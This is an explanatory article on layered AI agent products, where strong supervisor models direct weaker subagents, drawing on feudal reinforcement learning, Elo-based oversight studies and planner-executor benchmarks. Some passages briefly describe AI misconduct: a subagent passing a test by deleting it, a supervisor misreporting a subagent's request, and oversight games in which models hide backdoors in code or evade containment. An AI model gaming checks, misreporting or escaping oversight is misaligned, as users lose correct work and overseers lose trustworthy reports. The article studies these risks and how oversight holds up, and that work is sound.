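# Governing and Representing Weaker AI Agents Through Stronger Ones

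## How AI agents are arranged in layers, and what governing and representing mean

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools. It runs a command or a search, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. Developers now often build products in which several agents share a job and one of them, the supervisor, is in charge. The supervisor assigns tasks to other agents, called subagents, which report their results back to it. The industry usually calls a supervisor an "orchestrator", though some companies prefer "root agent" or "main agent".

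Subagents often run on weaker models than their supervisor does, mostly because weaker models cost less and respond faster. The user sees less of the work than in an ordinary chat. To direct the subagents well, the supervisor would have to set sensible tasks and limits, and notice when the work that comes back is wrong.

Requests also travel up from subagents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents lack the tool for asking the user questions. A subagent that gets stuck reports to its supervisor, and the user may hear of the problem only if the supervisor passes it on. A supervisor could be good at directing work but bad at passing on such requests.

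### One task, down and back up

For example, a user might ask a coding product to fix a failing payment test, a short program that checks whether the payment code still works. A strong supervisor reads the request, gives the repair to a small, cheap subagent, and keeps the job of checking the repair and answering the user.

For a task this small, the supervisor might do better to handle everything itself. In its documentation for the multi-agent beta of the Responses API, which developers' programs use to call its models, OpenAI recommends a single agent when one short run is enough or when each step depends on the one before. GitHub found that its own coding agent, Copilot CLI, delegated needlessly. Subagents repeated searches and failed on out-of-date file paths while the main agent sat idle.

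The subagent starts with almost none of what the supervisor knows. A model's context is the text it has in front of it while it works, and each agent has its own. Anthropic describes the handover in its Claude Code documentation. An ordinary subagent does not see the user's conversation or the files that the supervisor has already read. It gets a message in which the supervisor summarises the task, along with its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. If the user mentioned earlier that the payment settings had moved to a new folder, the subagent will know this only if the supervisor wrote it down. (Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.)

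Developers separate the contexts on purpose. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, argues that logs and exploration notes bury the useful information in a conversation, and that models perform worse as a conversation fills up with less relevant detail. The subagent therefore keeps this material in its own context and sends back a summary. But information can be lost when the supervisor writes the task and again when the subagent writes its report.

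The supervisor still has some control over a subagent while it works. In OpenAI's Responses API, an agent can create a subagent, send it a message, give it more work, wait for it, interrupt it, or list all the agents and their status. Once the root agent has the results, it combines them and writes the final answer.

The payment job does not get that far. The subagent runs the test, which fails, and traces the failure to a configuration file for the payment service. It tries to open the file, but the system denies it access. It then tells the supervisor, "I need admin access."

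### Governing and representing

Governing another agent means setting its goals and limits, checking its work, and correcting or stopping it. The supervisor governs the subagent when it tells the subagent to repair the test without touching live payments, and again when it reads the proposed repair and rejects it because the subagent deleted the test.

An agent represents another agent when it presents that agent's request or interests to a third party on its behalf. The supervisor represents the subagent if it tells the user that the subagent could not read the configuration file and has asked for admin access. The third party could also be a system administrator or another agent.

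A supervisor can govern without representing. It might respond to a subagent's request for admin access by telling it to use dummy settings instead, and never mention the request to anyone. This may be the right decision, since many tests should run on dummy settings. An agent whose only job is to carry subagents' requests to an administrator represents without governing, because it speaks for the subagents but cannot change their tasks, inspect their work or stop them.

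Some products let certain requests skip the supervisor. When a Claude Code subagent running in the background tries an action that needs permission, the software shows the user a prompt that names the subagent, and the user approves or refuses, so no agent has to argue for the request. Codex does something similar in interactive sessions, according to the setup page of OpenAI's *Subagents*, but when nobody is available to approve, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent workflow. Representation matters most in that situation, and when a subagent writes a sentence in its report instead of triggering a formal prompt. The supervisor then has to decide what the sentence means and whether to tell the user.

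### Rank, capability and authority

An agent's rank, capability and authority are easy to confuse. Rank is its position in the hierarchy, meaning who assigns work to whom. Capability is what it can do, which has to be measured on a stated kind of task. Authority is the right to instruct or permit an action. In the payment example, the supervisor has the higher rank and the greater capability, but it has the authority to grant the admin access only if the user or someone else entitled to give it that authority has done so.

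An agent can supervise others without running on a stronger model. In OpenAI's Responses API beta, the subagents share the root agent's model, so that model gives the root agent no advantage over them. Claude Code also runs a user-defined subagent on its parent's model unless someone chooses another.

A strong model can also advise a weaker one from outside the chain of command. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a design in which a smaller model does the whole task and consults a larger one when it can't reasonably resolve a decision. The larger model replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never calls tools or writes anything for the user. Anthropic presents this as the reverse of the common pattern, in which a large orchestrator delegates to small workers.

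According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the company's software rejects any pairing in which the working agent is more capable than its advisor, though the two may be equally capable. The rules for listing subagents include no comparable check, so a developer could apparently put a small model in charge of a large one.

A subagent can also have access that its supervisor lacks. In one of Anthropic's sample configurations, a lead agent on a large model delegates to a researcher on a small one, and only the researcher has a connection to the code-hosting service GitHub.

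None of this determines what an agent is allowed to do. Agents in Anthropic's system share one filesystem and one set of stored credentials. OpenAI's Agents API likewise lets subagents inherit the main agent's configured external tools and the credentials for them. An agent may therefore be technically able to do something nobody has approved.

Claude Code marks this boundary explicitly. A subagent's report reaches the supervisor under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it "carry no authority from you", where "you" is the user. Messages from the supervisor to a subagent also lack the user's authority. The subagent treats them as ordinary direction of the task, but they do not count as the user's approval for a pending permission prompt. In the payment test, the supervisor may tell the subagent to try another route, but "go ahead, you have admin access" from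 the supervisor would not unlock anything that needs the user's consent. It is harder to determine who can give that consent when a request has passed through several intermediaries.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea of layered control is older than language models. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy of learning programs modelled on a feudal estate. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. In the feudal version, each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers and hands out their rewards. Each manager also answers to a manager of its own, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

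One of the design's two rules is "reward hiding", under which a sub-manager earns its reward for doing what its manager asked, whether or not that helped with the larger goal. If it fails at its task, it gets nothing, even if it happened to satisfy the manager's own goal. This lets the lower levels become competent at small tasks before the top level has ever succeeded.

"Information hiding" restricts the data available at each level. A sub-manager has no access to its manager's task, and the manager's superior has no access to the choices the manager made to carry it out. Managers do need information about whether a task succeeded and roughly what resources it used.

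Dayan and Hinton tried this on a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current region. It kept estimates of how long the path would be after each possible order, and updated an estimate only when the levels below had carried out the order.

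The feudal system was slower at first than a standard learner without layers, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later found the goal much faster. A similar pattern appeared when the experimenters moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system and advised caution in interpreting the results.

They also acknowledged that hiding information can lead to worse results, because a sub-manager that knew its manager's real purpose could sometimes skip the manager and do better. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose.

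Later work loosened the rules and extended the idea. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used neural networks for a Manager and a Worker inside one agent, and let the Worker see some of the outside reward. The Worker learned to maximise

$$R_t + \alpha R_t^I$$

where $R_t$ is the reward from the environment, $R_t^I$ is the reward for following the Manager's goal, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second counts. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) moved from parts of one agent to separate agents. There the manager sends a worker a message that fixes the worker's reward, for example by making it larger the closer the worker gets to one of three objects. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the common principle: each level tells the one below what to achieve and leaves open how.

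Today's layered products share this structure, but the mechanism is different. A supervisor in Codex or Claude Code writes instructions in ordinary language to subagents that have already been trained, instead of training them with rewards while they work. The subagents therefore have to understand their instructions from the start, which Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers did not need to do.

The old risk still applies to subagents. A subagent told only to "make the payment test pass" can do so by deleting the test, much as a sub-manager is rewarded for completing a badly chosen task.

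The feudal system also had governing but nothing like representing. Its hierarchy could pass success and cost upwards, but it had no channel for a request such as "I need admin access." When a manager ordered an impossible move, the sub-manager could not report what was wrong, so the designers had to add a time limit to make the system eventually move on.

### Layered agents in current products

OpenAI released subagents in Codex to all its users in March 2026. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had similar features.

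Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a strong agent supervising weaker subagents. An "Engineering Lead" running on Claude Opus 5.5 delegates to a code reviewer and a test writer, both running on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests sending work to Haiku to control costs. OpenAI's guide to Codex, which uses model names from earlier in 2026, recommends GPT-5.5 for demanding agents and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini for lighter subagent work such as scanning files.

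Subordinate jobs do not always go to smaller models, though. In one of OpenAI's sample teams for reviewing code, the fast GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark explores the code and GPT-5.4-mini checks documentation, but the reviewer, also a subagent, runs on the full GPT-5.4.

The products also differ in how deep the hierarchy can go:

| Product | Model a subagent runs on | Layers of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Its own setting if the developer defined it in advance; otherwise the supervisor's model | 1 |
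| Claude Code | The parent's model, unless someone chooses another | Up to 3 by default |
| Codex | The user's choice for each agent; Codex can choose if the user does not | 1 by default |
| Responses API multi-agent beta | The root agent's model | No fixed limit |

The number of layers matters because a subagent that starts its own subagents is also a supervisor, though not necessarily a strong one. Anthropic gives the example of a main conversation on Opus that starts a reviewer on Haiku. Any subagents the reviewer starts also run on Haiku by default, so at the second layer a small model supervises its equals.

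Cursor, which makes a code editor, assigns models to roles by strength. Its planner agents use "the smartest models" to split a goal into pieces, and its worker agents generally use faster, less expensive ones. Cursor tested the system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. It reported that quality was similar for every mix of models it tried, including runs that used one model for everything, but that costs differed enormously.

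That is decent evidence that cheap workers can be good enough for a job of this kind, but weaker evidence about supervision. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, every configuration of the new system reached 100 percent on the test suite, so the scores cannot show which planner directed its workers better.

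## How the capability of a supervisor and its subagents is compared

Before calling a supervisor "more capable" than its subagents, a developer needs to decide what kind of ability to measure and find a test that at least one of them sometimes fails. Cursor's SQLite test did not meet this second requirement.

A general score combines results from many kinds of work. For example, users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. A score on one kind of task, such as the share of competition maths problems that a model solves, is narrower but often more relevant to the task being done.

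A model's capability can also depend on its role. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models take turns setting questions for each other and answering them. Three other models acted as judges, checking each question and its reference answer before the opponent saw it. A questioner gained points when the opponent got a valid question wrong, and lost a point for an invalid question. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3 percent of the questions it was given but came last as a questioner, because the judges rejected 30 percent of the questions it wrote. Rejected questions often had reference answers that contradicted the questioner's own working, or code whose output depended on an unstated software version. The rankings in the two roles had a correlation of 0.758, so skill in one was a fair but imperfect guide to skill in the other.

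*League of LLMs* (2025) found a similar split in programming, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved other models' questions well but wrote some of the easiest questions itself. This matters because supervising another model includes writing sound tests for it.

When a test has become too easy, the models' written work can still help distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that model judges comparing this work in pairs could find signs of ability that the scores no longer showed. However, the judges underestimated the maths ability of the reasoning models of early 2025.

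### The Elo formula

Chatbot Arena reports its ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and $E$ is the player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. For gaps of 200 and 400 points, the formula gives

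$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.5}} \approx \frac{1}{1.316} \approx 0.76 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91$$

A player with a 400-point lead is a 10-to-1 favourite, and one with a 200-point lead is roughly a 3-to-1 favourite. Predictions depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

An expected score of 0.91 predicts how one model will fare against another, not how often it will do a job correctly. For example, two models could both fix nearly every simple payment test while users strongly preferred one model's explanations.

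Points on one scale also don't convert into points on another. In LivingArena, GPT-5.5 finished 368 points above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.89. But that rating covers both setting and answering questions, while a Chatbot Arena rating reflects users' votes.

### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives each model two ratings, one as overseer and one as the system under oversight, because the overseer checks while the other system tries to get past the check. The paper mainly examines whether weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, which is the opposite of a strong supervisor directing weaker subagents.

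For each game, they paired every available overseer with every available opponent and recorded how often the overseer won. They then found the ratings that best reproduced those results under the Elo formula, where $d$ is the overseer's rating minus the opponent's. They compared these game ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

They proposed that skill at a game follows general ability along a slope with two flat ends:

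$$E_d = E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\min(\max(g,\, g_1),\, g_2) - g_1\bigr)$$

where $g$ is a model's general rating, $E_d$ is its rating in the game and $E_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest rating on the curve. The formula treats any $g$ below $g_1$ as $g_1$, and any $g$ above $g_2$ as $g_2$. Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above $g_2$ it has nothing left to gain, much as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. In between, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points in the game. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and both players are on the slope of the same curve, a general gap of 400 points shrinks to 200 in the game, and the stronger player's expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.76.

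Engels and colleagues tested the curve with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The results showed the curve's two flat ends and the slope between them, with some deviations among the lower-rated models.

They then moved on to four games that resemble oversight:

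| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after a three-round argument | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
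| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a five-turn simulation | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates in the last column are estimates from the fitted lines. They assume a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, until the chain reaches a system 400 points above the first overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps at 80 percent each would give 51 percent. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest success rate.

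These estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points, from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 to ChatGPT-4o at 1377, so no two models that played were 400 points apart. A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, which helps make the Debate figure look much better than the others.

The percentages also cannot be reversed to find how often a strong overseer would succeed with a weak system. Each role has its own curve, so exchanging the two models' strengths does not simply exchange their chances of success. The 9.4 percent for Wargames does not imply that a stronger overseer would succeed 90.6 percent of the time. The same subtraction for Debate would give a stronger judge a 48.3 percent chance, which is worse than a coin toss.

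The slopes are a better guide to the reverse case. In all four games, more capable overseers tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for strong supervisors. (The exception was BoolQ, one of the four question sets used for Debate, where the judges' results were mostly flat.)

A weak opponent made oversight easier less consistently. In the fitted lines for Debate and Wargames, the opponent's general ability made little difference to how hard it was to oversee. In Backdoor Code, weaker models were easier opponents, mainly because they often failed to produce a working program with a hidden fault. When they did produce one, it was about as likely to escape notice as a stronger model's. A supervisor could therefore look effective only because its subagents are too weak to produce such programs.

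The games also leave out most of a supervisor's work, such as dividing up a job, writing instructions for a subagent and passing on its requests. The researchers told one side to work against the other, whereas an ordinary subagent may simply misunderstand its task.

### Whether a stronger agent can predict a weaker one

A supervisor that could predict its subagents would know which tasks to give them and where to expect mistakes. The familiar argument supports only half of the intuitive claim that a stronger agent should predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts the stronger.

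The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea into a more general argument. *Vingean uncertainty* explains it using Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win.

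A hypothetical second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the weaker player's own probabilities for what Deep Blue would do. On each turn, the weaker player therefore makes the same predictions for both machines. But the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the player missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

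The argument does not apply to very simple, closed games, where both players may already know the best move. It also does not show that the stronger player can predict the weaker, because *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, makes the claim in one direction only. A strong chess player may know the best move in a position without knowing which of the many other moves a beginner will choose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a less competent agent could be hard to predict if it searches among options that the other agent handles badly.

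Even a strong model has difficulty predicting another model's exact behaviour. *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper on whether models can learn about themselves by introspection, reports that when GPT-4o was trained to predict the behaviour of Llama 70B, a smaller model from Meta, its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent. Llama 70B's accuracy in predicting itself was 48.5 percent. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used a separate model to propose prompt changes meant to either flip a target model's answer or leave it the same. The separate model predicted the target imperfectly, so the researchers tried each change on the target and sent the failed ones back for revision.

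Weaker models may also be harder to predict because they are less consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions and inferred an underlying belief for each case. The strongest models came close to always acting one way when the belief was above a threshold and another way when it was below. Weaker models' choices followed their beliefs only loosely. The paper predicted the models' behavior with a statistical method rather than another AI agent, but a supervisor would face the same inconsistency.

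For many decisions, though, a supervisor only needs to know whether the subagent will succeed. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) asked three models to forecast whether six others would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The forecasters saw each question and a short description of each answering model, and learned the results after every round of 25. They were right 79.1 percent of the time, or 81.5 percent when they also placed bets in a fictional currency.

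That result is less impressive when compared with a very simple rule. Four of the answering models got at least 90 percent of the questions right, and the other two, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3 Haiku, got 22 and 38 percent. Always predicting "right" for the strong four and "wrong" for the weak two would have been correct about 86 percent of the time, without reading the questions. However, the rule relies on the models' overall records, which the forecasters did not have at the start. They initially overrated the weaker models on harder questions, and in the betting version their accuracy rose from 75.3 percent in the first round to 87.2 percent in the last. This improvement may have come mostly from learning which models were weak.

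*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with harder maths problems. It measured how often a forecast ranked a problem that the model solved above one that it failed, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.743 and 0.768 when forecasting the success of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The problems' difficulty labels alone scored 0.756. Forecasts by gpt-oss-120b of its own success scored 0.859, although it gave usable forecasts for only 78 percent of the problems. The outside forecasters were probably weaker at maths than gpt-oss-120b, so the gap fits Vinge's direction of the argument, but it would also fit a general advantage for models predicting themselves.

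Asking the subagent to predict its own performance is also risky. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Claude models improved. Models can also be overconfident about finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent reviewing completed tasks estimated the success rate at 77 percent when the true rate was 22 percent.

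Past results look more dependable than either model's opinion. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted a held-out model's failures from the records of other models. On the same kind of ranking measure, the best method scored 0.88, against 0.74 for a simple majority vote. A related method did little better than chance on one older model, and the paper attributes such poor results to sparse test data.

LivingArena also found that models' weaknesses persist. When a model had failed in a subject, it failed 31.4 percent of later questions from the same questioner in that subject, compared with 7.1 percent where it had not failed before. The difference remained when another model wrote the new questions. A supervisor with a good log of its subagents' mistakes may not need to be much more capable than they are to predict the next failure.

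### What a single number leaves out

The gap between two models can vary greatly between kinds of task. Yang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B on four sets of problems, one of them in two versions. They also tested a set-up in which several agents, all running on the same model, discuss candidate answers and approve one.

| Problems | gpt-oss-120b, one attempt | Gemma 4 31B, one attempt | gpt-oss-120b, group |
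|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 56.8% | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Engineering entrance exams | 41.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| College science | 62.1% | 70.3% | 89.7% |
| Biology, evidence supplied | 19.0% | 44.4% | 74.2% |
| Biology, broader text-only set | 30.5% | 42.0% | 81.3% |

Working alone, Gemma leads gpt-oss by 8 points in college science and 29 in the engineering exams, so an average would hide most of what a supervisor needs to know when it assigns a task. However, the group of gpt-oss agents beats a single Gemma attempt on every set, so a developer who compares the models without considering their set-ups could easily get the ranking backwards. On a held-out set of the maths problems, the group uses about 34 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) as a single attempt.

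Context also affects how well an agent performs. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, and in nine out of ten trials its answer changed from 623 to 622. When asked separately whether the addition would change its answer, GPT-5.5 said it would not. In a layered product, a supervisor that passes on one wrong fact could make a strong subagent perform like a weak one. Access can matter just as much, as with the researcher subagent that has the only GitHub connection.

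A capability score also doesn't measure honesty or shared goals. In the oversight games, the same models played both sides, and a high rating as overseer didn't show whether a model would work for the user outside the game. A very capable supervisor could misreport a subagent's request, and might do so more convincingly than a weak one. A rating gap doesn't show whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes either, which affects how well one can check the other. Experiments that swap the models between roles test more directly which one should be in charge.

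## Whether the stronger model belongs at the top

A direct way to test whether the stronger model belongs at the top is to have it direct a weaker one, then swap their roles. Most experiments of this kind have a planner, which decides the steps of a task, and an executor, which carries them out with tools. The planner does part of a supervisor's job by setting the work, and in some designs it also monitors progress and changes the plan.

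The results are mixed. A strong planner matters most in several of these experiments, and a strong executor matters more in others. One of the best scores comes from a small model directing much larger ones.

### Sixteen pairings in five domains

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentCARD, a benchmark for comparing teams of this kind. The researchers tested all 16 planner and executor combinations of four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7), including the four in which one model fills both roles. The tasks came from five domains: general tool use, clinical record systems, questions about financial documents, olympiad maths with a Python tool, and software repair.

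The planner receives the task and the list of tools and writes a single numbered plan that names the exact tool and inputs for each step. It is instructed to leave the executor nothing to decide. The executor then works through the steps without further input from the planner, reading what each tool returns and trying something else if a step fails.

The software tasks produced the widest spread of scores:

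| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 68.0% |

The best team follows the usual arrangement, with the stronger model at the top. When each of the four models is paired with itself, GPT-5.4 scores highest and MiniMax lowest. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax beats every other combination, and swapping their roles lowers the score from 76.2 to 48.1 percent.

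Strength doesn't explain other pairings as well. Claude and GLM do about equally well with their own plans, yet GPT-5.4 solves 60.0 percent of the tasks with GLM's plans and only 31.7 percent with Claude's. Jiang and colleagues also tried small open models as planners. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 8.1 percent of the tasks with its own plans, but GLM solved 72.0 percent with GPT-OSS-20B's plans. GLM did worse with its own plans and far worse with GPT-5.4's, so a developer who chose the planner by general ability would have missed the better pairing.

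### The cost-matched baseline

A mixed team usually costs less than the more expensive model working with itself, so comparing raw scores would be unfair to one side or the other. Jiang and colleagues instead ask what the same money would have bought if the developer had divided the tasks between the two single-model teams. For a planner $p$ and an executor $q$, the baseline is

$$w = \frac{\text{cost}(p,q) - \text{cost}(p,p)}{\text{cost}(q,q) - \text{cost}(p,p)}, \qquad \text{baseline} = (1-w)\,\text{acc}(p,p) + w\,\text{acc}(q,q)$$

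where acc is the success rate, cost is the average cost of a task, and $w$ is held between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented prices, that the $p$ team costs 10 cents a task, the $q$ team 2 cents and the mixed team 4 cents. Then $w$ is 0.75, because 4 cents a task would pay for the $q$ team on three quarters of the tasks and the $p$ team on the rest.

The scores for GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing imply the same share. The baseline is a quarter of 68.2 plus three quarters of 20.2, which is 32.2 percent. The mixed team scored 76.2 percent, beating its baseline by 44 points, the largest gain in the study. The largest loss was 36 points, for Claude planning and GLM executing. That team scored 32.0 percent against a baseline of 68.0, which is also GLM's score when working with itself.

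The +44 and −36 results involve four different models, although Jiang and colleagues' introduction presents them as the same pair with the roles swapped. When the +44 team's roles were swapped, so that MiniMax planned and GPT-5.4 executed, the team scored 8.1 points below its baseline.

The 44-point gain is also due in large part to MiniMax doing badly when paired with itself, which lowers the baseline. When Jiang and colleagues compared against the best that any of the four single-model teams, or a mix of them, could do for the same money, the gain shrank to 8.0 points. The best gains in general tool use, maths and clinical records also shrank, to between 2 and 10 points, and finance had no real gain to begin with. Choosing the right pair therefore helps, but by much less than 44 points, and choosing the wrong pair can still lower the score by 36 points.

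### What an upgrade is worth in each role

A developer who can afford only one better model needs to know which role should get it. Jiang and colleagues answer this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors whose efforts depend on each other. It measures how much the result changes when each contributor joins, averaged over every order in which they could join.

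With two roles there are only two orders. Let $a_{SW}$ be the team's accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, $a_{WS}$ the accuracy with a weak planner and a strong executor, and so on. The planner upgrade is worth $\phi_P$ and the executor upgrade $\phi_E$:

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{WS})$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{WS} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{SW})$$

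Take an invented team that solves 40 percent of its tasks with two weak models, 60 percent with only the planner strong, 50 percent with only the executor strong, and 75 percent with both strong. Upgrading the planner first adds 20 points, and upgrading it after the executor adds 25, so

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(75 - 50) = 22.5$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(50 - 40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(75 - 60) = 12.5$$

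The two values add up to 35, the whole improvement from 40 to 75. In this example the planner should get the better model.

Jiang and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of open models from the same family, one small and one large:

| Domain | Upgrade | Planner upgrade | Executor upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| Software repair | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | +20.0 | −0.5 |
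| General tool use | GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | −1.5 | +12.6 |
| Olympiad maths | GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | −3.1 | +28.1 |
| Financial documents | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | −5.7 | +34.3 |

Their explanation is that the two kinds of task are difficult at different stages. The hard part of a clinical task is mostly choosing the one correct call to the records system, and a good planner has already made that choice. For a financial question, the executor has to find the right figures in long documents. In one set of finance runs, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task on average while the executor read 239,071, so most of the chances for error came after planning, however good the plan was.

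In finance, the stronger planner even made results worse. The small Qwen model planning for the large one answered 60.0 percent of the questions, slightly more than the large model planning for itself (57.3 percent). The large model planning for the small one answered only 20.0 percent, the worst result of the four combinations.

These values depend on the particular upgrade as well as the domain. When Jiang and colleagues replaced MiniMax with GLM, upgrading the executor still helped more than upgrading the planner in finance, maths and general tool use, but by only 6.0, 3.1 and 1.1 points. Each score in the study is typically uncertain by two or three points either way, so the smaller two leads could easily be noise. Claude planning for Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6 percent of the maths problems, about the same as Claude in both roles, at a twelfth of the cost. The 27B model was apparently good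 enough to carry out Claude's plans, even though the other maths results suggest that the domain needs a strong executor.

That result also shows why developers like to put the expensive model on top even when it isn't most needed there. The executor rereads a growing record of tool results on every turn and typically costs about six times as much as the planner, so using a cheaper model as the executor saves far more money than using one as the planner.

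The stronger model can also review plans instead of writing them. In a further test on general tool use, Jiang and colleagues added a verifier, which reviews the plan before the executor starts and can send it back for revision up to twice. GLM planning for MiniMax scored 69.9 percent. Adding GPT-5.4 as the verifier raised the score to 83.8, which beat GPT-5.4 planning alone (80.4) and cost slightly less. When GPT-5.4 planned and GLM verified, the score fell from 80.4 to 75.3. GPT-5.4 was the better planner, so a verifier seems to help when it could have written a better plan than the one it reviews.

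### Two studies that favour a strong planner

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 23 planner-executor pairs on 84 office tasks in banking, travel booking, workplace chat, and email and calendars. In a typical task, the pair had to pay a bill, or book a hotel if its rating was above 4. They ran each pair five times and concluded that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor.

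Three pairs of models were tested in all four combinations, so the formula from AgentCARD can be applied to their scores too. In the table, the model that scored higher when paired with itself counts as the stronger one.

| Weaker and stronger model | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Planner upgrade | Executor upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% | +17.8 | −5.3 |
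| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% | +20.9 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | −0.2 | +3.0 |

The GPT pair is the clearest case for making the stronger model the planner. The choice of executor hardly matters when GPT-5-mini plans, and a GPT-5-nano planner does worse with GPT-5-mini executing than with another GPT-5-nano. The Gemini pair needs the stronger model in both roles, since using it in only one lowers the team's score by more than 20 points. The two DeepSeek models score so similarly when each is paired with itself that it makes almost no difference which one plans.

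Larger models did not always make better planners. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.9 percent when paired with itself and 80.6 percent when the larger Claude Opus 4.1 planned for it.

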